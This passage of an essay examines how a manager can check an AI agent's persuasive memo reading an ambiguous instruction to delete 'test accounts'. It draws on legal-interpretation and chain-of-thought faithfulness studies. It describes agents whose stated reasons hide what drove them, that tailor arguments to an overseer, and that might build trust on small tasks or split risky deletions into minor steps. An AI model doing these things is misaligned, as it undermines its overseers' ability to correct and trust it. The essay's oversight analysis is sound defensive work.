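Suppose the company's salespeople set up trial accounts for prospective customers, some of whom have started keeping real work there. Nobody had these accounts in mind when the manager wrote her instruction, and she first hears of them from the agent's memo.

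According to the memo, she wanted a tidy screen, so the trial accounts should be removed. She may agree, and later remember this as what she wanted from the start. The argument might instead have been that she wanted to remove accounts nobody was using. She might have agreed with that too, kept the trial accounts, and just as sincerely remembered that as her original intention. In either case, her intention would have come from the argument, even though the memo presented it as one she already had.

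Even without a prior intention, some readings are better supported than others. No sensible reading of "test accounts" includes every account on the system. The manager also has wishes that cover situations she never considered. She doesn't want customers to lose their work, whether or not she was thinking about that when she wrote the instruction. If a prospective customer saved a file in a trial account yesterday, that fact counts heavily against deleting the account.

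This reply rules out bad readings, but it may not show which of the remaining ones is right. Suppose somebody opened a trial account twice and then forgot about it. Whether to delete it depends on how much the manager values a clean demo compared with avoiding a small risk of annoying someone. Until she has decided which matters more, neither reading is better supported, and a persuasive memo can determine what she decides.

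The manager could test whether her values already decide the matter by reading a memo for each side. If she would reach the same verdict whichever memo she read first, her values probably do decide it. If the order would change her verdict, she is making a new decision, and she would do better to ask what she wants done now than what her instruction meant. A court has less freedom than the manager, who can rewrite her instruction. Under *Loper Bright*, it has to find a single best meaning even if Congress never considered the problem.

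### AI-written opinions without an answer key

Judges and lawyers have always had to interpret texts without an answer key, and some now use language models to do it. Grimmelman and colleagues criticise several who do. The boldest is Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer who gave Anthropic's Claude the briefs in 37 Supreme Court cases and asked it to decide them. Claude reached the same result as the Court in 27. In the other ten, Unikowsky often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's, and he concluded that Claude could already do a justice's job.

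Grimmelman and colleagues point out that this undermines Unikowsky's test. Agreement with the Court was supposed to measure Claude's accuracy, but Unikowsky sets the Court's answer aside when he finds Claude's more convincing. The only measure left is whether Claude persuaded him. He may be right about some of those ten cases, but counting cases can't show that he is.

According to the legal news site Above the Law, Justice Elena Kagan was also impressed, and complimented Claude's analysis of a constitutional clause in another of Unikowsky's experiments. Unikowsky later had Claude answer the questions the justices had asked in a case he had argued himself. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, write that many of the answers sounded plausible but that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question.

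Grimmelman and colleagues separate two claims someone might make about a persuasive opinion. One is that its quality is evidence of careful reasoning. This used to be a fair inference, just as a good essay was evidence that a student had understood the course, because few people could write either without doing the work. Language models have weakened both inferences, and at least two of the article's three authors have stopped setting take-home exams.

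The other claim is that a persuasive opinion deserves authority however it was produced. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that a court's authority depends on an honest attempt to reason. They imagine a judge who lets her pet octopus pick the winner and then writes a flawless opinion. This objection about legitimacy matters less to the manager, who could accept any method that reliably picked the right accounts. Her difficulty is with the first claim, because she can judge how the agent reached its reading only from the memo.

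### Small changes, opposite answers

Grimmelman and colleagues also reran several published experiments in which language models had interpreted legal texts. One concerned a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the date a spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had asked an OpenAI model which one did. The model gave "second" a probability of about 95% as the next word in its answer, and "first" less than 1%.

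A later version of the model favoured "first" by more than two to one. The favoured word also depended on the sentence, changing from "first" in "the ___ filing" to "second", by five to one, in "the date of the ___ filing". When the researchers made the question multiple-choice, most of the models they tried favoured option A, whichever answer that was.

Judge Kevin Newsom, who sits on a federal appeals court, ran another experiment. He asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted, and got a yes. Grimmelmann and colleagues ran his questions 1,000 times on an older OpenAI model and got yes about twice as often as no. When they opened with "whats landscaping mean?" instead, they got no six times as often as yes.

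An overseer who reads only the finished memo can't see this instability. A slightly different phrasing might have led the agent to the opposite reading of "test accounts", and it could have defended that reading just as fluently.

The other side's best answer is that a language model only has to improve on what courts already do. Arbel and Hoffman concede that nobody can know for certain what the parties to a contract intended. Courts have to guess anyway, and their methods are expensive and leave room for arbitrary choices. Newsom notes that judges rarely explain why they picked one dictionary definition over another. In a later case, he put the same question to three models ten times each and found that their answers shared a common core.

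That is a fair standard, but meeting it requires some way to compare the two methods. Consistent answers don't provide one, because models can agree for a bad reason, as they did about option A. Newsom was also reassured that the first answers matched his own impression of how people use the word, but this uses his judgment to check a tool that is supposed to inform it. Newer models may well be more consistent than the ones in these tests, which would make them easier to check, but the checker would still need to know what counts as a correct reading.

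### Using ordinary readers as the answer key

If the correct reading of a rule is the one ordinary readers would give it, researchers can find it by surveying those readers. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, used an earlier survey in which more than 1,300 people had judged whether insurance policies covered particular losses. The survey had 138 scenarios, with about 30 judgments on each. The researchers gave the same scenarios to 15 models and worded the question in nine ways.

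Models gave the same answer to all nine wordings of a scenario in only nine of 2,070 cases, counting each model's response to each of the 138 scenarios as one case. That result overstates the problem somewhat, because a few of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether the model disagrees that somebody is not covered. GPT-4, the most consistent model, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the scenarios.

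GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. With the wording that worked best for it, and after the researchers had used the survey to calibrate its scores, it matched the majority in 83% of scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have matched 61%. In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her, but only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage.

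The study deliberately focused on models with little training beyond the basic stages, and all of them are now old, so its error rates are weak evidence about current systems. Its method is more useful here because it shows that researchers can score some disputed readings. But a survey measures only how readers understand a text. Thirty strangers could tell the manager how they understand "test accounts", and she might still have meant something else.

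*Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the study, advises judges not to ask chatbots directly what a legal term means. It disputes the assumptions behind the practice, including that a model's training text reflects natural language use and that developers optimise chatbots to make correct statements about ordinary language. In the paper's own test, very slight changes to a question, of a kind a judge might make by accident, produced opposite answers.

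Waldon and colleagues would instead let judges use a chatbot to find arguments they have overlooked. Grimmelman and colleagues accept a similar use, but they warn that if a model argues better for one reading than for the other, that is not evidence for the first reading, because the difference may have arbitrary causes. This warning applies directly to the persuasion test.

This seems to conflict with the debates about stories, but in those debates the text probably gave the side with the right answer more to quote. An advocate for the right reading of a rule has a similar advantage if old messages or past practice support that reading. Neither side has this advantage if both have only the same ambiguous sentence to argue from.

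### How far models disagree about a rule

One of Isaac Asimov's laws in *I, Robot* forbids robots to let a human come to harm through inaction. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at Princeton and the Carnegie Endowment, describes how GPT-4 applied this law while playing an elevator operator. The researchers told GPT-4 that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, and that two passengers who seemed unaware of this wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in. The law's wording supports that reading, though few people would want an elevator to act on it.

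To measure such disagreement, the researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. Five models then judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each rule. At least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the rules, and in over 85% for a rule requiring replies to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

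The researchers then took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and told all the models to interpret them in the same way. They tried 12 strategies, including reading narrowly, reading broadly, and various principles that courts use. They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the interpreters think a reply complies, the entropy is:

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

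The disagreement score is 0 when the models all agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 1 when they split evenly. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no shared strategy. Some rules improved under most strategies, and others improved under only a few.

Without instructions on how to read a rule, all five models favored broad readings overall, though most read a few rules narrowly. An agent with the same tendency might choose the wider deletion before considering anything specific to the test accounts.

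Rewriting the rules reduced disagreement too. In this part of the study, a single model applied all 12 strategies to five rules, which included these three:

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
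| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the rewritten rule is easier to agree on partly because it requires less. A soup recipe plainly doesn't condone torture, while whether it discourages torture is debatable. The researchers acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended. For example, if the manager wanted only labelled accounts deleted, five models that all favour the wider deletion are all wrong.

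Consistency is more valuable when the person giving the instruction had no prior intention for the interpreter to get wrong. Suppose the company announces that its agents will leave an item alone unless an instruction to delete clearly covers it. The manager can then word her instructions accordingly, and an argument about the trial accounts can be right or wrong, depending on whether "test accounts" clearly covers them. There will still be borderline cases, but the agent can no longer win by proposing a purpose she never had.

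### Arguing for what a model believes

An advocate can argue for something it doesn't believe even when the question has no agreed answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether doing so makes a model less persuasive. They collected moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether human-level AI threatens humanity, and asked four models for their views five times and then again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which no model's answer changed with the rewording, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs.

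The models then argued in debates and consultancies before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they defended the side they had originally favoured. This is encouraging because it suggests that an interpreter may argue less convincingly for a reading it doesn't believe. Being persuaded would then be evidence of what the interpreter thinks the instruction means, but evidence of the actual meaning only to the extent that the interpreter is good at working it out.

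The judge's prior beliefs may also explain the result. In debates, it picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time regardless of who was arguing, and Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial role. If the judge shared most of the debaters' opinions, which is plausible for models trained on similar text, the debaters would win more often on the side they believed even if they argued equally well for both. A separate model, GPT-5, compared individual arguments without knowing which ones matched the author's beliefs, and found the arguments *against* a model's own beliefs clearer and more relevant. So a reader who rewards polish could favour the insincere memo.

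The models also adjusted their positions to their audience. Before some of the arguments, the researchers let a model choose its side and described a judge who would probably disagree with its beliefs. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to prefer, but rarely switched when they had no description. An agent that knows its manager hates clutter might argue for the wider deletion because she will like it. Her tastes are some evidence of what she meant, but she may hate clutter and still have meant only the labelled accounts.

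### The missing experiment

No study appears to have tested how well overseers judge an AI's disputed readings of instructions. The legal studies measured the models' own answers, without checking whether people could tell a good argument for a reading from a bad one. Carro and colleagues used no human judges.

An experiment could have people write short instructions for an office task, such as sorting accounts, files or expenses. Each author would then privately record whether their instruction covers each item on a list of borderline cases, or that they had never considered it. An AI interpreter would write a memo arguing for or against including each item, with the side chosen at random. Some authors would review memos about their own instructions, and other participants would review memos about other people's. A comparison group would get the relevant facts without an argument.

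Where an author had recorded a definite answer, the researchers could count how often people accepted right and wrong readings and calculate a likelihood ratio. They would need about 300 independent judgments of right readings and 300 of wrong ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 80% and 70%. They should also include memos in which the AI defends the reading it favours, since a real interpreter chooses its own side. For the instructions that participants hadn't written, a separate survey could show how ordinary readers understand the words, and so whether the memos move people towards the author's meaning or the common one.

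Items the authors had not considered would need a different measure, because there would be no recorded answer to check either reading against. The researchers could show half the authors a memo for including such an item and the other half a memo against, then ask them a week later what they had meant when they wrote the instruction. If each group remembered meaning what its memo supported, the memos would have created those intentions. Some authors should skip the private list at the start, because being asked about an item might lead a person to form an intention about it.

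## What else can an overseer weigh besides the argument?

An overseer can also look at what the interpreter did before it settled on a reading, how it has read similar instructions, and how its earlier readings turned out. In *Skidmore*, Justice Jackson listed thoroughness and consistency among the factors to weigh, and he respected the Administrator's experience. These qualities were hard for an agency to fake because they required staff and years of work. An AI system can imitate some of them in seconds, so the overseer has to look for evidence of them outside the interpreter's memo.

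### Thoroughness

A long agency record used to be fair evidence of work because people had to hold the meetings and write the pages, but the length of what an AI interpreter writes is poor evidence of care or candour. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) compared how much reasoning 12 AI models wrote with how often they acknowledged what had influenced their answers, and found no consistent relationship. The model that wrote the most ranked tenth for acknowledgment, and the one that wrote the second least ranked second.

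The manager in the test-accounts example can use the company's access log to check how thoroughly the agent investigated, as long as the agent can't edit the log. If the log shows that the agent never opened the billing records, it hasn't properly investigated whether the dormant accounts belong to customers, however long its memo is. A log showing that it opened all the relevant records is weaker evidence in its favour, because opening a file takes almost no effort and the agent may have ignored what it found.

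### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

If the manager can check every step of a short argument, it doesn't matter why the agent chose its reading. But usually she checks only a few steps and trusts the rest. That trust makes sense only if the memo is what researchers call faithful, meaning that it gives the reasons that actually led the agent to its reading.

One way to measure faithfulness is to plant a hint. Young gave the models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The models did so 70% of the time, ranging from 40% to 90% by model. Young reports that a 2025 study using the same types of hint found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese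 model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, so the figures depend heavily on how researchers run the test.

These figures describe the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which an overseer may never see. By a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 88% of their reasoning but only 29% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Young thinks the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that final answers leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, if the agent chose the wider deletion because it had noticed that the manager hates clutter, its memo may not mention this.

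Reasoning may also come too late to explain an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research in which models settled on an answer early but kept producing reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a hint might prompt a model to reconsider an answer and find a genuine reason for it.

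For an overseer, a more useful question is whether the explanation helps her predict what the system will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models judge cases, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how the first model would judge a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

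gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the errors. Raising accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, would remove a third of them. Explanations written by other models helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that outsiders lack, which is a good reason to read the memo.

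But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car go straight, explaining that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men.

The manager can run a similar test by inventing an account. Suppose the memo says the accounts should be deleted because nobody has logged in for six months. She could describe an equally dormant account that paid an invoice in March, predict the agent's answer from the memo, and then ask the agent. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes a related check, replacing a stated reason with its opposite to see whether the answer changes. She could start a fresh session and tell the agent that staff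 never forget to label test accounts. If it still recommends deleting the unlabelled ones, its recommendation probably didn't depend on staff forgetting.

A real reason can fail that check if a second reason would have been enough on its own. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also warns against relying on a single run, because a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. A reason that passes every check may still be a bad one, since the checks can show that dormancy drives the agent's choice but not that dormant accounts are test accounts.

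### Consistency with earlier readings

The manager can check whether the agent is consistent without judging any argument. She or a program can give the agent the same instruction in ten fresh sessions, with small changes of wording, and count how often it arrives at each reading.

When an overseer repeats a question, inconsistent answers are more informative than consistent ones. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman put Judge Newsom's question, whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, to two models ten times each. GPT-4 said yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice, while Google's Gemini 1.5 leaned towards no all ten times. An overseer who had tested only one of them might have mistaken its consistency for accuracy.

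Consistency is a better reason to trust an agency's reading than an AI system's. A reading that an agency has kept for twenty years has usually faced lawsuits and new officials who might have changed it. An AI system can repeat the same mistake a thousand times in an afternoon without any such test.

The agent shouldn't see its earlier readings during the check. One of Young's hints told the models that they had chosen a particular answer in a previous conversation. When this hint changed their answer, the models acknowledged the hint only 36% of the time, the lowest rate for any of the five written hints. An agent that sees its old reading may therefore stick to it and give other reasons. The manager should also count the contradictions before she asks about them, because a skilled arguer can nearly always explain why two cases are different.

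### Experience as a track record

Zaic points out that a court giving an agency credit for expertise must either investigate how much expertise the agency has on the question or assume that it has some. A company can investigate an AI interpreter more easily, by testing it on instructions whose writers have already recorded what they meant.

An agent's track record has to be long to be useful. If the agent makes no mistakes in 30 independent test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. After 300 cases without a mistake, the limit is about 1%. The company also has to tell the overseer the results, because the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they received the correct answers.

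A system's track record applies only to the version that produced it and to similar cases. Nielsen and colleagues note that Google's earlier model, Bard, had given Newsom a more neutral answer about the trampoline than its successor gave them. A good record on sorting files is also weak evidence of how a system will handle deleting customers' data. An agent with goals of its own could even have a reason to be reliable on small matters until someone trusts it with a large one.

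### Judging before reading the memo

If the manager writes down what her instruction requires before she opens the memo, that can help keep her from being swayed by whatever she reads first. Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested how much reading order matters in *First Impressions* (2026). They asked 278 people to consider buying four Amazon products for a friend. Everyone read the product description first. Some then read an AI summary of customer reviews before the reviews themselves, and others read the reviews before the summary.

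The AI summaries had more influence when people read them first. The reviews had about the same influence whichever came first, and only the reviews could override a first impression. People often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. The manager should therefore read the instruction and the account records before the memo, and not rely on noticing the memo's influence afterwards.

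Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's gives only partial protection. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates first but still moved about halfway towards the AI system's estimates on average. They seemed to move further under time pressure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 206 cases in which a person's recorded answer differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had been least confident and 36% of the time when they had been most confident. Only 27 people took part, but the pattern matches the experiments on single AI advisers, in which unsure people gave in most easily.

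Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's can also lower accuracy when the AI is good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors difficult cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75%, so this AI deserved a good deal of trust, and nobody had asked it to defend a wrong diagnosis. An overseer who doesn't yet know whether her interpreter deserves trust has more to gain than these doctors did from forming her own view first.

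The manager should also hide her view from the agent until it has finished its memo. Everett and colleagues had told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. In a sample of cases where it had received that answer, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't. An agent that knows what the manager thinks may just agree with her, and she would then mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

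Some judges already decide a case before using AI. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), Judge Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case, in areas of law he knows especially well. Nielsen and colleagues are wary of this order. They cite a study of a Chinese court where judges reached a decision and then had a language model justify it. The model always supported the decision, so the judges could easily overlook errors that suited them. A manager who has recorded her reading learns more from a memo that argues against it than from one that defends it.

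### Changing what the overseer sees

Nielsen and colleagues blame part of the problem on the chat window, which shows one answer from one model and hides how much answers vary. They warn that seeing any single answer can anchor a person's thinking. They demonstrate ChainForge, an open-source tool that sends several versions of a question to several models at once and saves the questions and answers in a dated file. A related prototype highlights matching sentences in the same colour, so a reader can see where the answers agree and differ. They show that ChainForge makes Newsom's experiments easier to repeat and check, but they didn't test whether judges decide better with it.

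They also prefer highlighting the important parts of a document to replacing it with a summary. An overseer could use highlighting to check quotations. The memo would link each quotation to its source, where the manager would see it highlighted in the full message. In the debates about science-fiction stories, verified quotations helped AI judges more than the arguments did. A genuine quotation can still mislead, as when the agent quotes a message about forgotten labels and leaves out the reply saying someone has since fixed them. Reading the whole thread helps the manager notice such omissions, but it takes longer.

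A limit on length is easier to impose. AI systems lost their persuasive lead over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held them to roughly human speed and length. But a correct reading sometimes needs a long explanation, so the company could limit the argument to a page and let the agent attach any number of records.

The manager could also ask the agent for the best case against its own reading, much as Waldon and colleagues would have judges use chatbots. Nielsen and colleagues doubt that this helps much in a chat window, where the answers may still be unstable and anchor the reader. The agent also controls how strong the opposing case is, and a weak one makes its own reading look better. It would be safer to have a separate system write the opposing case without seeing the first memo, though this would cost more to run.

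Adding overseers is the most demanding option because it takes up people's time. If they all read the same memo, the same trick may fool them all, so one colleague should decide from the instruction and the records alone. If that colleague disagrees with everyone who read the memo, the memo may have misled them, or it may have given them a fact the colleague lacked. The group can then look for such a fact.

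This matters most in hard cases. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges turn to AI mainly when they are stuck, which may be when AI is most likely to fail. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some support for this concern. On 122 low-confidence questions, one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right but brought no clear gain when it was wrong.

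### Letting the interpreter break ties

The overseer can also set aside the interpreter's opinion until it is stuck between two readings. Zaic's tie-breaking rule treats an agency's opinion this way. Even at a tie, the agency wins only if its reasoning is valid, thorough and informed by experience. Zaic does not require consistency because courts already treat an early or long-held reading as evidence of what a statute means, so they should count it before they reach a tie.

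Zaic thinks that a badly reasoned agency position would hardly ever reach a tie. That is plausible when the agency argues about as well as its opponents. But a skilled AI interpreter could argue well enough to bring a poor reading to a tie, and under the rule that reading would then win.

How easily it could do this depends on what counts as a tie. Townsend (2026), in *Comments on Highly Recommended Article Extending Skidmore "Deference" Approved in Loper Bright*, thinks a tie probably covers a range around 50-50. He quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote, when he was an appeals judge, that he called a statute clear if one reading was ahead by about 65 to 35, while some colleagues seemed to require 90 to 10 and others 55 to 45. Zaic replied in a comment that a tie should mean exactly 50-50, because any wider range is arbitrary and a judge who leans 55 to 45 should choose the likelier reading.

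Suppose the manager is 70% confident that "test accounts" means only the labelled ones. The table shows how much the agent's memo would have to lower her confidence before a tie-breaking rule let the agent make the wider deletion.

| She sees a tie when | Confidence in the wider reading the memo must produce | Factor by which it must raise the odds |
|---|---|---|
| The readings are exactly equal | 50% | 2.3 |
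| Neither reading reaches 55% | Just over 45% | 1.9 |
| Neither reading reaches 65% | Just over 35% | 1.3 |
| Neither reading reaches 90% | 30%, which she already has | None |

With a wide range, the agent only has to create doubt, which is easier than convincing the overseer. Zaic's strict version avoids this but would rarely apply. An agent that can move her to exactly 50% can also probably move her to 51% and win without the rule.

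The company could instead break ties against the agent. Zaic compares his rule to the rule of lenity, under which a court that can't choose between two readings of a criminal statute picks the one that favours the defendant. Townsend makes a similar comparison to disputes about facts, where a tie goes against whoever has the burden of proof. If the accounts stay when there is a tie, the agent gains nothing by creating a tie. Some real test accounts will also remain, but that does little harm in this case.

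### Raising the standard with the stakes

How certain the overseer needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let L be the harm of deleting a customer's account and B the benefit of deleting a test account. Deleting an account is worthwhile on average only if:

P(test account) > L ÷ (L + B)

If losing a customer's records is 99 times as bad as leaving a test account in place, the manager needs to be more than 99% sure that the account is a test account before deleting it. Starting from even odds, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio above 99. No single adviser in Jones and colleagues' main comparisons achieved a ratio above about 2, so finding a memo persuasive isn't enough by itself to justify this deletion. Documentary evidence might be enough, such as a log showing that the company's testing tool created the account.

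If the agent hides the accounts for the demo instead of deleting them, hiding them wrongly might do no more harm than leaving clutter visible. The overseer then needs to be only a little over 50% sure that the agent is right, and even a moderately informative memo could be enough.

Higher stakes mean she needs more evidence, and they are also a reason to give the memo less weight. A system with its own goals has more to gain from deceiving her when the stakes are high, and its record on minor tasks is less relevant. The company, not the agent, should decide which actions count as high-stakes, for instance by listing those it can't undo. It should also assess related actions together, or an agent could delete 50 accounts in 50 steps that each look minor.

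Asking whoever wrote the instruction is often easier than any of these checks, but the agent can include an argument in the question, such as "Should I remove the unused accounts that are cluttering the demo too?" A standard form would avoid this by having the agent state that 50 accounts have no test label and ask whether to delete, keep or list them.

### Checking the test-accounts memo

Suppose the manager applies these checks to the original memo. Before opening it, she writes down that she meant the accounts labelled as tests, wanted a tidy screen on Friday, and hadn't thought about unlabelled accounts. She doesn't show this to the agent.

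The access log shows that the agent read the log-in history of all 50 dormant accounts but never opened the billing records. In ten fresh sessions, it chooses the wider deletion seven times and the narrow one three times, so it might easily have chosen a different reading from the one it argues for confidently in its memo. The overseer then asks about an invented dormant account that paid an invoice in March. The memo's reasoning implies that the agent would delete this account, but the agent says to keep it. Payments evidently affect its decision, yet it didn't check whether any of the 50 accounts had made one.

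The interpreter's track record is good, with 38 correct readings out of 40, but none of the 40 involved customers' data. The memo quotes two messages in which staff admit forgetting to label test accounts. The overseer opens the messages and finds that they are genuine, so she has learned something true from the memo. The messages make it more likely that some of the dormant accounts are tests, but they don't show which ones.

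The company can't undo a deletion, so she looks for records. The testing tool's log shows that the tool created 45 of the 50 accounts. She approves deleting the labelled accounts and has the agent hide all 50 dormant ones for Friday's demo, which gives her the tidy screen she wanted. The following week the agent checks the 45 against the billing records in case a customer has taken one over, and she keeps the other five. This takes her perhaps half an hour, which she couldn't spend on each of thirty memos a day. For actions the company can reverse, she reads the instruction first, glances at the access log and checks a few readings at random.
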